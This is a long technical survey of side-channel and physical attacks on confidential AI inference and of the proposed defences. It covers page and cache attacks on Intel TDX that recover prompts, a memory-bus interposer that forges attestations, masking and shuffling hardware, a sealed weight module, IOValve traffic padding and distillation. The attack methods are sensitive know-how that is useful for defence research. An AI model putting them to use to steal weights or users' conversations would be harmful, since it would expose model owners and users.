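Jo and colleagues also attacked a model protected by TDX, running on the main processor. They assumed the service already had defences against known attacks on prompts, such as watching lookups in the embedding table. The software skips neurons whose output is zero, so they could tell which neurons were active by blocking pages. By watching just 100 neurons in the first layer, they recovered both prompts and responses with a BLEU score above 0.95. BLEU measures how much two texts overlap, and 1 is a perfect match. The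 attack slowed the model by only 4% to 7%.

Unlike the tokenizer attack, this one doesn't require the attacker to send any prompts, but it does require the weights of the public model that the victim started from. A private LoRA adapter gave little protection, because the attacker could compensate by watching 400 neurons instead of 100. The attack depends on software skipping the weights of inactive neurons, so it would not work on software that multiplies by every weight each time.

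### Whose problem is it?

Intel and AMD both leave it to software developers to prevent such leaks. Intel calls the attack "architecturally permitted observation" in its announcement *TDXRay* (2026) and says that software inside the TEE can prevent it by following Intel's guidance. AMD's bulletin *TDXRay* (2026) puts the techniques outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX, and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. TDXRay's four methods are specific to Intel, but other researchers have demonstrated cache attacks on AMD's encrypted virtual machines. Google's security review of TDX 1.5 also excluded attacks on memory access patterns but acknowledged the risk.

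This is a reasonable division of labour for cryptographic code, whose authors are used to hiding which data it accesses. Tokenizers are text-processing software, and their authors had little reason to keep table lookups secret. A customer can confirm from an attestation which tokenizer is running, but would need to know about this kind of leak to realise that the choice of tokenizer matters.

#### Making every lookup look the same

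Hornetz and colleagues tested a table designed so that the host can't tell one lookup from another. Lookups took 53 to 369 times as long, which they consider acceptable because each one still took only microseconds. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, consider this approach impractical. On a server with an H100, their tuned version made the tokenizer 19 times slower and roughly tripled the average wait for the first token. The two teams seem to have had different workloads in mind, with Hornetz and colleagues thinking of short prompts, where running the model takes most of the time. An H100 can process a prompt so quickly that it has to wait for a slow tokenizer.

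OTRO stores the table in a secret, shuffled order. The first time the tokenizer needs an entry, it fetches the entry from its shuffled location and keeps a copy in a small buffer. If it needs that entry again, it scans the whole buffer to find the copy and also fetches an unused dummy entry from the table. Either way, the host sees one access to a new, apparently random location. The program has to reshuffle the table after a set number of lookups, and reshuffling is slow. But the tokenizer's table never changes, so OTRO can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle the used ones in the background while the GPU works.

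With prompts of realistic length, the protection did not delay the first token on three of the four models tested. This supports Intel's position that software can close the tokenizer leak with tolerable overhead. But the host can still see how long the prompt is and when it arrives, and developers would have to find and fix every other part that leaks, including any code that skips neurons.

A less demanding defense is to keep the table's layout secret. Lee and colleagues argue that this gives no real protection because an attacker can locate the entries by sending chosen prompts. They cite TDXRay as evidence, but its search relied on llama.cpp always arranging the table the same way. A secret layout might therefore slow the attack, even if it doesn't prevent it.

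#### Separate cores and limits on the host

Giving the model its own cores protects it much better from other customers than from the host. Turning off simultaneous multithreading would stop the attack in *Detokenization Leaks*, though it would reduce performance by 25% to 35%, according to the paper. But three of TDXRay's four methods work from other cores, and the host can use the fourth, TSX-Probe, on the virtual machine's own core each time the machine stops.

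Stopping the host from spying in these ways would require changes by Intel. Hornetz and colleagues suggest two, neither of which they tested. The first is to let customers turn off page blocking for virtual machines that never need to move, which would defeat SEPTrace. The second is a cache that separates data by encryption key, which would remove the conflicts behind Load+Probe and TSX-Probe. In the meantime, a monitor inside the virtual machine could look for unusual numbers of page faults, although Jo and colleagues designed their attack to cause as few as possible.

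### TEE.fail: stealing the key behind the attestation

TDXRay leaves attestation intact, so the user is at least talking to a genuine TEE. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked that guarantee in *TEE.fail*, first disclosed in October 2025. They built an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and lets an attacker record the signals passing through. Using second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools, they built their setup for less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000.

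The recorded data is encrypted, but Intel's server processors encrypt it deterministically:

ciphertext = *E*(key, address, data)

Nothing in this formula changes from one write to the next, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The attacker can't decrypt a value directly but can recognise it when it reappears.

That was enough to extract the key that authenticates an Intel machine's attestations, which a small protected program holds. To sign, the program fills a table with precomputed values, then looks values up according to successive pieces of the key. The team recorded the encrypted values as the program filled the table and matched them with the ones it looked up later. Each match revealed a piece of the key, and the team could recover all of it from a single signature. The attacker needs control of both the machine's operating system and its memory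 slots, which the machine's owner has.

The machine was fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust status. With its key, the team could sign attestations for software running unprotected on any computer. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check with the attestation of a GPU in a different computer, and ran a chatbot interface this way. They did not try to steal a model's weights, but a key server like the one in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design would presumably release the key to the weights unless it had another way to identify the machine. Such an attack would be far more damaging than TDXRay, because the attacker could read the model and all its users' conversations directly.

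Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside an encrypted virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, though not the keys behind AMD's own attestation. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted data from the host's software, but not from someone connected to the memory itself.

Neither manufacturer plans a fix. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the attack remains out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same of physical attacks in general. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Its older technology for personal computers varied the encryption with each write but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, while the server version supports up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that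 waiting for better hardware isn't realistic.

The available alternative is to check where the machine is. Some services now accept only processors in known, physically secure data centres. This is sensible, but customers then have to trust the operator's physical security, which weakens the original promise. It may also fall short of what the most valuable models need. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that calls for TEEs with protection against physical attacks at its two highest security levels. Intel and AMD say their server TEEs don't provide that protection.

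### What a TEE isolates

A TEE stops the operator's software from directly reading the weights or the conversation, which is a large improvement on an ordinary rented server. It also closes some of the easier side channels. For example, Nvidia-style GPU protection disables performance counters, which MoEcho's GPU attack on prompts needed.

The software attacks on TDX recovered text, not weights. A plausible reason is that the memory addresses a tokenizer accesses depend on the text, while a standard model without experts or skipped neurons uses all its weights in much the same order whatever their values, so the addresses reveal little about them. Forged attestations are therefore a bigger concern than page and cache activity for someone protecting weights, while someone protecting prompts has to worry about both.

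Memory encryption also doesn't prevent leaks through power use and radiation, which Hornetz and colleagues exclude from their study. Secure weight modules are a proposal to prevent these physical leaks with sealed hardware. TEEs that protect an inspector's measurements would also need to address them, since a forged attestation would make the measurements worthless.

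## Hiding the signal inside the processor: PermuteV

A processor can limit physical leaks by disguising them. Correlation power analysis (CPA) works only if the attacker can predict a value the chip will compute and that value appears at the same moment in every trace. Cryptographers have long countered this with masking, which mixes the value with random numbers so that attackers can't predict it, and shuffling, which changes the order of the work so that they can't predict when the value will appear. PermuteV, a processor design for small devices, applies shuffling to neural networks with very little extra circuitry.

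### Masking: splitting a value into random shares

A masked chip doesn't compute with a secret weight *w* directly. On each run it picks a random number *w*₁ from 0 to 255 and works with two shares:

*w* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ (modulo 256)

Modulo 256 means numbers wrap around to 0 after 255. Suppose the weight is 77. If the chip picks 200, the other share is 133, because 200 + 133 = 333 and 333 − 256 = 77. On the next run it might pick 31, which makes the other share 46. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the chip multiplies each share by 3 separately. With shares of 200 and 133, this gives 88 and 143 after wrapping. The chip adds these only at the end to get 231, which is 3 × 77.

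Each share takes every value from 0 to 255 equally often, whatever the weight is. A prediction based on the weight therefore does not correlate with anything the chip handles at any single moment.

But the chip handles both shares, and together they determine the weight. In the simplest case, a secret bit is split into two random bits that match if the secret is 0 and differ if it is 1. Suppose power rises by one unit for each share that is 1. The total is then 0 or 2 if the secret is 0, and always 1 if the secret is 1. The average is 1 in both cases, so ordinary CPA finds nothing. But the spread differs, and an attacker can detect that by squaring each reading's distance from the average. If the shares appear at different times, the attacker first combines two samples from each trace, much as Horvath and colleagues did in Kraken to strengthen an unmasked signal. This second-order attack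 also amplifies noise, so it usually takes more traces.

Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019), in *MaskedNet*, built the first masked hardware for neural networks, on a programmable chip. Their network read handwritten digits and used only +1 and −1 as weights. They split the inputs instead of the weights, which also prevents the attacker from predicting the sums. A first-order attack succeeded with about 200 traces when the random numbers were switched off, but failed with 100,000 when they were on. A second-order attack still succeeded with only about 3,700 traces. The team designed MaskedNet to stop only first-order attacks, and their laboratory setup had little noise.

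Ciphers often use arithmetic that wraps around, but neural networks usually don't, so when MaskedNet subtracted a random number from a pixel, the result kept its sign. A bright pixel gave a positive result about 75% of the time, and a dark one about 25%. MaskedNet tried to hide the sign with circuits designed to draw the same power for a 0 and a 1, but the difference became detectable after about 40,000 traces.

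In their later design, Dubey and colleagues masked every bit separately. This removed the sign problem but made addition slower and more complex. Carrying a digit requires an AND operation, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. When each input is split into two shares, one AND becomes four, and the chip needs fresh random bits to combine their results safely. The design used 4.7 times as many look-up tables, the basic logic blocks of a programmable chip, but took only 3% longer because it processed other neurons while waiting for each addition.

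The team recorded two million traces, which took a week, and found no first-order leak in the hidden layers. They argue that resisting a few million traces is enough for such small networks, since an attacker could recover the weights from about that many ordinary queries anyway.

### Shuffling: moving the target in time

If a multiplication is equally likely to happen at any of *p* moments, only one trace in *p* has it at the moment the attacker is examining. The correlation falls by a factor of *p*, so the attacker needs about *p*² times as many traces. With 16 possible moments, an attack that needed 200 traces would need about 51,000.

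That rule assumes the attacker looks at a single moment. An attacker who adds up the samples from all *p* moments always captures the multiplication, along with the noise from the other moments. The attacker then needs only about *p* times as many traces as without shuffling, or 3,200 in this example. Shuffling makes the attacker collect more data but doesn't remove the leak.

Dubey and colleagues added a simple form of shuffling to their masked design by starting each layer at a randomly chosen neuron. This took only 16 more look-up tables. With about 1,000 neurons in a layer, an attack should need about a million times as many traces under the *p*² rule.

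Random delays are easier to undo. In *ShuffleV*, Narkthong, Luo and Xu (2025) attacked a version of Ibex, an open-source processor, that inserts dummy instructions at random. The dummy instructions changed the length of each trace, so the team kept only traces of similar length, in which the computations mostly lined up. Recovering each of five weights took 10,000 to 37,000 such traces, compared with 150 to 670 on the ordinary Ibex. The dummy instructions made the calculation about 37% slower.

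The shuffling routine can also reveal the order it chose. Software often uses the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. The program chooses that item by dividing a random number by the number of items left and keeping the remainder. *BlackJack* (2023) identifies this step as the source of a leak. An attacker who can read the remainders can put the pieces of each trace back in order. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) replaces the division with a masked calculation, which added 4% to the running time of a layer with 100 neurons and 0.5% with 1,000.

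### How PermuteV reorders a loop

*PermuteV* (Narkthong and Xu, 2025) puts the shuffling into the processor itself. It is also based on Ibex, which uses the open instruction set RISC-V. PermuteV changes the order in which a program's loops go through a neuron's weights and inputs.

A small added circuit picks a random starting point and goes through the list in blocks of four or eight, in random order within each block. With 16 weights numbered 0 to 15, blocks of four and a start at 3, it might handle weights 5, 3, 6 and 4, then 7 to 10 in another order, and so on until it wraps around to 0, 1 and 2. A full shuffle would require a larger circuit and could slow processors with caches, because the program would jump around in memory. Even with small blocks, each weight lands in each position about equally often over many runs.

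The random numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, a circuit that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value. The prototype always used the same starting value to make the experiments repeatable. A real product would need an unpredictable source, since an attacker who knew the sequence could undo the shuffling. The circuit also reduces a random number modulo the length of the loop, and this kind of step leaked in software. Narkthong and Xu didn't test whether radiation from the circuit reveals the shuffled order.

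Shuffling doesn't change the result, because a sum of whole numbers doesn't depend on the order of its terms. New instructions use the shuffled position to calculate memory addresses, so each weight is still paired with its own input. The compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, rewrites a loop only if its length is fixed, its positions follow a known formula and no step depends on another's result, apart from running totals. Typical neural network loops meet these conditions, and programmers don't have to change their code.

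### What a million traces showed

Narkthong and Xu ran PermuteV on a programmable chip at 50 megahertz and held a magnetic probe over it while it multiplied 16 inputs by 16 secret weights. They recorded one trace for each of a million random inputs. On the ordinary Ibex, recovering each weight took between 22 and about 1,100 traces.

On PermuteV, an attacker who had to rely on their own earlier guesses recovered only the first weight. This took about 50,000 traces with blocks of four and, oddly, only 5,200 with blocks of eight. In an easier test, where the attacker was told all the earlier weights before each guess, they recovered 10 of the 16 weights with blocks of four and 4 with blocks of eight. Longer loops were better protected, and most loops in real networks have at least a few hundred steps.

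In the easier test, recovering the last weight took only about 1,100 or 2,200 traces, because shuffling can't change the final sum. This could be a more serious weakness than the results suggest. The paper assumes that attackers can choose the inputs, but its tests used only random ones. If every input but one is zero, the final sum depends on a single weight, regardless of when the chip handled it. An attacker might then be able to recover the first layer one weight at a time, though deeper layers would be harder, as with BarraCUDA.

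The paper also reports no attack that adds up samples from all positions, and a million traces is a modest limit compared with BarraCUDA's 20 million.

With blocks of four, PermuteV used 4.1% more look-up tables than the same test system with an ordinary Ibex, and it ran at the same clock speed. Narkthong and Xu call the added running time negligible because the loop contains the same number of instructions. That's plausible, but they give no measured running times and no energy figures.

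Narkthong and colleagues did measure both for ShuffleV, PermuteV's predecessor. ShuffleV keeps four upcoming instructions in a buffer and randomly picks one whose inputs are ready to run next. This works on any program without a special compiler, but the processor has to track which instructions depend on each other, and it often stalls when the program branches. On six image networks with up to 25.6 million parameters, ShuffleV took 9% to 13% more clock cycles. A smaller network used 14% more energy per inference, or 22% more with dummy instructions added.

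In a test with five weights, ShuffleV's shuffling alone protected the fifth weight against an attacker with a million traces, but the attacker could narrow the other four down to five candidates. Adding dummy instructions protected all five and made the calculation 42% slower. PermuteV seems to have much lower overhead, but the evidence on ShuffleV's overhead is better.

### Noise designed to fool a classifier

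Masking and shuffling mainly protect a model's weights. *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (Yan, Chang and Zhang, 2023) aims to protect the model's architecture. It considers two cloud customers who share a programmable chip. One measures voltage changes and uses a neural network to identify the layers of the other's model. The proposed defence, AIAShield, adds power noise calculated to mislead that network, as small changes to an image can mislead a classifier.

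AIAShield's noise is meant to steer the attacker towards a bad architecture. The original models averaged 60.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the set of small images that ModelSpy also used. Copies trained from the recovered architectures averaged 42.9% with AIAShield's noise and 51.8% with random noise. On handwritten digits, AIAShield made little difference, and with random noise the copies were slightly better than the originals, because an incorrectly recovered architecture can still perform well.

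AIAShield added about 10% to the accelerator's look-up tables. It also worked against four attack networks that its designers hadn't used to calculate the noise. But the paper doesn't describe an attacker who trains a network on traces from a protected chip, and that network could learn to ignore the noise. The noise also wouldn't do much to protect weights, because it follows a pattern fixed in advance for each model, while CPA relies on how traces change with the input.

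### What each defence leaves exposed

| Design | Extra look-up tables | Extra running time | What an attacker may still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | 173% | 127% | Architecture; weights, by combining samples |
| Bit-by-bit masking with shuffling | 377% | 3% | Architecture; the user's input |
| ShuffleV | 23% | 9–13% | Architecture; some information about the first weights in a loop |
| PermuteV | 4–6% | Not measured | Architecture; the final sum of each loop |
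| AIAShield | 10% | Not stated | Weights |

PermuteV reorders the multiplications inside a loop but doesn't change how long the loop runs. An attack like ModelSpy, which relies on the length and overall activity of each layer, would probably work almost as well as before. Dubey and colleagues don't try to hide the architecture because, they argue, it is of little use to someone without the data or computing power to train a copy.

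Users' inputs get less attention than weights. The bit-by-bit design loads the input image unmasked, and its leakage test detected the resulting leak. The team accepted the leak because it treated only the weights as secret, which would be a poor choice for a service that handles medical scans.

### Would this work on a data-centre GPU?

Masking would at least double the main work. If *X* holds the inputs and *W* the weights, splitting the weights turns one matrix multiplication into two:

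*XW* = *XW*₁ + *XW*₂

The chip would also need a fresh random number for every weight on every pass, which is a billion per token for a model with a billion weights. Splitting the inputs instead, as MaskedNet does, needs far fewer random numbers but still requires two multiplications. An operator might therefore need about twice as many GPUs, before counting activation functions and other non-linear steps, which are harder to mask. Yan and colleagues cite a masked AI chip that had 64% more area and used 5.5 times as much energy.

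Floating-point numbers are a further obstacle because they don't wrap around, and a large random share can make a small weight lose most of its precision. Suppose a chip using the 16-bit format splits a weight of 0.003 into 8 and −7.997. The chip has to round −7.997 to −7.99609375, so the shares add up to about 0.0039, an error of 30%. A smaller random share would keep more precision but reveal more about the weight. Models with integer weights avoid this problem, though their non-linear steps would still need masking.

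Shuffling is more promising, because a GPU could add up its products in a different order without doing more multiplications. But rounding would then make the result vary slightly from run to run, and the GPU would have to keep its memory accesses orderly to stay fast. Narkthong and Xu leave larger processors to future work.

A GPU that adds up 2,048 products in groups of eight can start at any of 256 groups. At BarraCUDA's rates of 300,000 traces per 8-bit weight and two million traces a day, the *p*² rule gives a rough estimate of 27 years of recording. If the attacker could add up the samples from all 256 positions, recording would take about 38 days.

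## Sealed hardware for inference: the secure weight module and IOValve

Masking and shuffling disguise a chip's signals from an attacker who already has a probe over it. A sealed device would instead keep probes, other programs and the machine's operator away from the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sealed device called the secure weight module, which would store a model's weights and perform inference inside a tamper-resistant boundary. Nobody has built one, but researchers at Microsoft have built a narrower system called IOValve, a sandbox that controls what leaves a computer over the network, and when.

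### How the module would work

The closest existing device is the hardware security module, which banks use to protect cryptographic keys. A program sends it a document and gets back a signature, but there is no command for reading the key. The secure weight module would similarly take prompts and return responses, with no command for reading the weights. It would be much harder to build because it needs the equivalent of a whole GPU inside the seal. Cryptographers have also spent decades establishing what a signature reveals about its key, and there is no comparable theory of what a model's responses reveal about its weights.

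#### An interface for inference only

The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. A TEE depends on dozens of such components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues also expect the simpler design to make formal verification (mathematically proving that the device can't do certain things) more practical.

A sealed module would stop most of the software attacks described earlier. GATEBLEED, for example, needs a program running on the same core as the model, and an attacker would have nowhere to run one. But if the tokenizer ran outside the module, a host could still use TDXRay's attack to read the prompts.

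A narrow interface also limits how fast weights could leak if the device were compromised. Suppose a device produces 10,000 tokens a second from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so each token carries at most 17.6 bits. An attacker who controlled every token would need about 17 months to send out a trillion 8-bit weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, applies the same idea to whole rooms of hardware by physically limiting the outgoing bandwidth.

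#### Separate memory for the weights

The module's on-chip memory would have two parts, a write-once store for the weights and an area for inputs, intermediate values and outputs. Fixed pathways between them would prevent a faulty or malicious command from copying weights into the output. Keeping the weights on the chip would also defeat an interposer like the one in TEE.fail, which recorded traffic between a processor and its memory.

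Large models make this difficult. A model with 405 billion weights takes up 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight, while an Nvidia H100 has about 80 gigabytes of memory, most of it in chips beside the processor. The seal would have to enclose those chips too, and a large model would need several modules. An attacker could eavesdrop on the links between modules, so those links would need encryption, which Thiergart and colleagues already ask for between accelerators.

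Separating the memory does not reduce radiation from the arithmetic. The weights still have to reach the multipliers, where BarraCUDA and Kraken picked them up.

#### Fixed turns on the bus

A bus is a set of wires that several parts of a chip share. If two parts need it at once, one has to wait, and the length of the wait reveals something about the other's activity. The module would give each part fixed turns. One might get every odd clock cycle and the other every even cycle, whether or not they have anything to send. Each part's wait then depends only on the clock, though some turns are wasted.

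This removes leaks caused by competition for the bus, but the total response time can still vary. A model that exits early or skips neurons finishes sooner on some inputs. To hide this variation, the module would have to take the same time for every token or delay its answers until a fixed time.

#### An independent monitor

A separate circuit would monitor the chip and raise a fault if it carried out an invalid operation. This could catch an attacker who disturbs the supply voltage to make the chip skip a check, but not one who only observes, because a current sensor on the cable doesn't change what the chip does.

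Thiergart and colleagues warn that current accelerators have no protection against an attacker who extracts data by combining individually authorised operations. They suggest checking whole sequences of operations, or allowing only larger programs that someone has verified as a unit. An inference-only device has fewer operations to combine, which should make either approach easier.

#### The seal, and the power cable through it

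Sensors in the enclosure would detect an intrusion and trigger the device to erase its secrets. The BarraCUDA attack required removing a heat sink to place the probe, which a good enclosure would detect as an intrusion. The proposal doesn't explain how to erase write-once storage. One possibility is to keep the weights encrypted and erase the key, though the chip would then have to decrypt the weights every time it used them.

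Even a well-sealed module must draw power and release heat. A $3 sensor on a GPU's power cable was enough to recover the layers of many small networks, and enclosing the chip would not by itself change the current in that cable. Gekker and colleagues want the module to resist power and electromagnetic analysis by nation-states, but they leave the method to future specifications. A device could burn spare power to keep its total draw constant, but an idle module would then cost as much to run as a busy one.

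The weights are probably safer from someone outside the seal. When Brosch and colleagues measured a whole chip's power, they failed to recover weights when eight or more multipliers shared an input. The supply cable is therefore more likely to reveal the model's architecture and how busy it is.

### How close is it?

The secure weight module ranked eighth in importance on a list drawn from 68 candidate projects. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society scored the projects at a workshop. The ranking is weak evidence about this particular design, because the experts scored a one-line description of a tamper-proof enclave for weights, and specialists wrote the detailed proposal afterwards.

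The score itself also needs some care. The researchers converted marks from 1 to 5 into values of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, and the module averaged 35.54. Since only the top mark is worth more than 10, roughly a third of the scorers must have given it. Its cost-effectiveness was only 0.03, compared with 2.29 for a public collection of security guidance. That figure comes from

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing projects + 1))

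so a project scores badly if it is hard or if others are already working on it.

Several of the proposal's authors have commercial interests in AI security. Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security testing and audits to AI companies, and Lahav and Nevo own shares in it. The disclosure lists testing standards and audits among the recommendations that could bring Irregular business, but doesn't mention the module. RAND, a research organisation that employs some of the other authors, had reviewers without such interests check whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

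The design aims to lose less than 10% of performance, but there is no prototype to test. Gekker and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be building a fast enough inference chip, rather than adding the security features. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against states, and expect the full module to take several years. If work began when the proposal appeared in July 2026, the tamper resistance alone would be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030. Thiergart and colleagues hope to make their highest level of security available by 2028 or 2029, so the module may come too late to be included.

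### IOValve: a gate on a separate computer

*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different threat, software that leaks data on purpose. A company that fine-tunes a model on confidential data in the cloud relies on a huge amount of software, any piece of which might be malicious. Encrypting the network traffic hides its contents, but malicious code can still send data through a covert channel. For example, it might send a packet early for a 1 and late for a 0, and someone watching the network could read the message without breaking the encryption.

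Earlier sandboxes ran on the same processor as the code they were meant to contain, so that code could signal in many ways through shared caches and memory. IOValve moves the gate to a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor and memory. The card is the computer's only network connection. The customer supplies the software that runs on it and checks the card's attestation before handing over any keys.

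Every so often, the card copies waiting data from the computer into its own memory, encrypts it, and sends it from there. The copy matters because code on the computer can slow down anything that reads the computer's memory. When the team flooded that memory with requests, the delay on an ordinary network connection rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, which an observer could easily detect. When the card sent from its own memory, the delay rose from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds.

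#### Packets that always look the same

The card sends packets of one size at fixed intervals, whatever the computer is doing. It pads a packet when there is too little data to fill it, and sends a dummy packet when there is no data. Suppose it sends 1,000 encrypted bytes every 10 milliseconds, and an observer wants to know which of two answers the computer has produced.

| Time | Short answer (300 bytes, ready after 4 ms) | Long answer (2,600 bytes, ready after 23 ms) | On the network |
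|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 300 bytes and padding | Dummy | 1,000 encrypted bytes |
| 20 ms | Dummy | Dummy | 1,000 encrypted bytes |
| 30 ms | Dummy | First 1,000 bytes | 1,000 encrypted bytes |
| 40 ms | Dummy | Next 1,000 bytes | 1,000 encrypted bytes |
| 50 ms | Dummy | Last 600 bytes and padding | 1,000 encrypted bytes |

The last column is the same in both cases. In general, for any two secrets *a* and *b*,

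P(traffic | *a*) = P(traffic | *b*)

so the timing and size of the packets reveal nothing and, unlike with random delays, collecting more of them doesn't help. The price is some waiting and a lot of wasted capacity. The short answer sits for 6 milliseconds before it leaves, and the card uses 5,000 bytes to send 300.

The stream also has to continue when there is nothing to send, or its starts and stops would show when someone was using the model. IOValve therefore keeps its connections open until the system shuts down.

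This hides timing from someone watching the network, but not from the recipient, who decrypts the packets and can tell which are real. The timing gap in GATEBLEED's network test, about 500,000 cycles, is 0.25 milliseconds at 2 gigahertz. With packets every 10 milliseconds, that gap would move only about one answer in 40 to a later packet. But if the finishing times are spread evenly across the intervals, the average arrival time still shifts by the full 0.25 milliseconds, which a user could detect over a few thousand queries. A secure weight module that relied only on regular packets would have the same problem. To hide the difference from its users, it would have to delay every answer until the longest possible processing time had passed.

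#### What it costs

The team tested IOValve on two computers, each with one GPU, connected by a cable. The packets carried 256 kibibytes each (about 262,000 bytes).

| Task | Cost of IOValve |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3, with 8 or 70 billion parameters | 2.1–4.1% more time |
| Batch inference with the 8-billion-parameter model | 0.2–8.5% fewer tokens per second |
| Training a small model to simulate molecules | 3.4% more time |
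| Fine-tuning a larger molecular model | 5.1% more time |
| Sending a message, with no other work | From 77% to 2.8 times more delay |
| Bulk data transfer, with no other work | 17–39% less data per second |

At the batch size that produced the most tokens, inference slowed by only 1.4%. The network became much slower, but the GPUs spent most of their time computing, which hid the delay.

That advantage may be smaller on current hardware. The test machines used Nvidia's Tesla P40, a GPU from 2016, and a faster GPU would spend less time computing between messages. The inference test also ran without the cache that normally saves a model from reprocessing the whole text for each new token. With the cache on, GPUs exchange much smaller messages, which IOValve handles least efficiently because it pads them to full size.

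Lee and colleagues say that IOValve is less suitable for chatbots, whose prompts and answers vary unpredictably in length. Training and batch jobs suit it better because their machines repeatedly exchange similar amounts of data. Traffic between secure weight modules might be similarly regular, so IOValve's method could be more useful there than on the connection to the user.

IOValve doesn't protect against physical attacks, including those that measure power use or radiation. Its designers trust the cloud company's hardware and guards, arguing that a large provider has too much to lose by cheating and that few employees can touch the machines. The secure weight module is meant for attackers who can get to the hardware, so the two designs would protect against different attacks.

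### Copying the model through its answers

Even a perfect seal would let out the model's answers, which a developer could use to train a weaker model. This practice, called distillation, requires no probe, shared processor or access to the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and says they extracted billions of tokens from US models.

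Gekker and colleagues call distillation an open problem and suggest several ways to make the module's answers less useful for it. The module could withhold the model's written reasoning, give only the most likely tokens without their full probabilities, or add a little noise. Each of these measures would also make the answers less useful to honest users. The agencies recommend watching for suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers those accounts receive. The account checks would have to run outside the module, because they depend on who is asking and how often.

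Such defences seem to help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by about 90% to 99%. Even with that reduction, the earlier campaigns would have collected between 160,000 and 1.6 million exchanges. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that it is harder to stop companies from buying other people's conversations with a model.

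The weights are still worth protecting. A thief who has them gets the exact model without training an imitation, and can remove its safeguards with relatively little further training. The module also makes more sense for a model that few people can query. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company that uses its model internally for AI research, where most of the model's value comes from that work and outsiders see few of its answers.

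### Trusting, repairing and paying for a sealed box

The owner of a sealed module can't look inside to check that it works as claimed. A maker could keep a copy of the keys or add a hidden way to read the weights. Formal verification would show that the design is sound, but not that the factory built that design. Attestation doesn't prove this either, because the maker normally controls the keys it relies on. Gekker and colleagues think the module may need a different way to manage keys, but don't propose one.

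Thiergart and colleagues deal with a similar problem in network encryption by placing two devices from different suppliers in series, so that one dishonest supplier can't expose the data alone. This would work less well here, because each module has to use its weights unencrypted and a single bad module could leak everything it holds.

The module's protections against theft also make repairs difficult. An engineer can't open a faulty module without triggering the erasure. Detailed error reports might leak information about the weights, so Gekker and colleagues suggest signed reports with limited contents. A firmware update changes the measurements in the module's attestation, so users need to know in advance which new measurements to accept. Inference-only hardware could also become obsolete if a new kind of model needs an operation it doesn't support.

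The start-up Taalas goes further than a write-once store by building a model's weights permanently into the chip, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026). Each chip can therefore run only one model. These chips produce about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU, which suggests that dedicated hardware doesn't have to be slow. But changing the weights would require a new chip. The weights also may not stay secret, because a tamper sensor can't erase them and someone with the right microscope might be able to read them from the silicon.

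Cost may be the hardest objection. A special chip for a few very sensitive models would sell in small numbers, and Thiergart and colleagues say that companies must engage chip makers years ahead to get new security features. Sella Nevo, also a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that companies won't pay for this level of protection on their own, because each bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind if its rivals spend less on security. Nevo wants the US government to share its anti-tamper technology, some of which it has withheld, and to help build highly secure data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The first step would be small pilot sites that only run inference, which could also be used to test whether a sealed module is practical before anyone orders thousands.

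## Shields, filters and jammers around server racks

Nobody has built a secure weight module yet, so for now an operator who wants to stop physical leaks has to put the barrier around ordinary racks. Metal walls block radio waves, filters block fast signals on the power cable, and jammers add noise to mask what remains. Governments have protected secret equipment this way for decades. In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposes a cheaper version for data centres. This version would let a few thousand bits escape per second.

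### TEMPEST and its use for AI

During the Second World War, a Bell Labs engineer noticed that a distant oscilloscope reacted to an encrypting teletypewriter, and found he could read the original message from the oscilloscope. The US National Security Agency (NSA) later gave such leaks the code name TEMPEST, which now covers the defences too. The Office of Senator Wyden (2026) released a Congressional Research Service memo that lists the US government's four main countermeasures: keeping outsiders hundreds of feet away, shielding the equipment or the room, running many devices at once so that their signals mask each other, and filtering the signals or adding to them. Cloud data centres already get some of this protection as a side benefit of running many computers together and keeping strangers at a distance.

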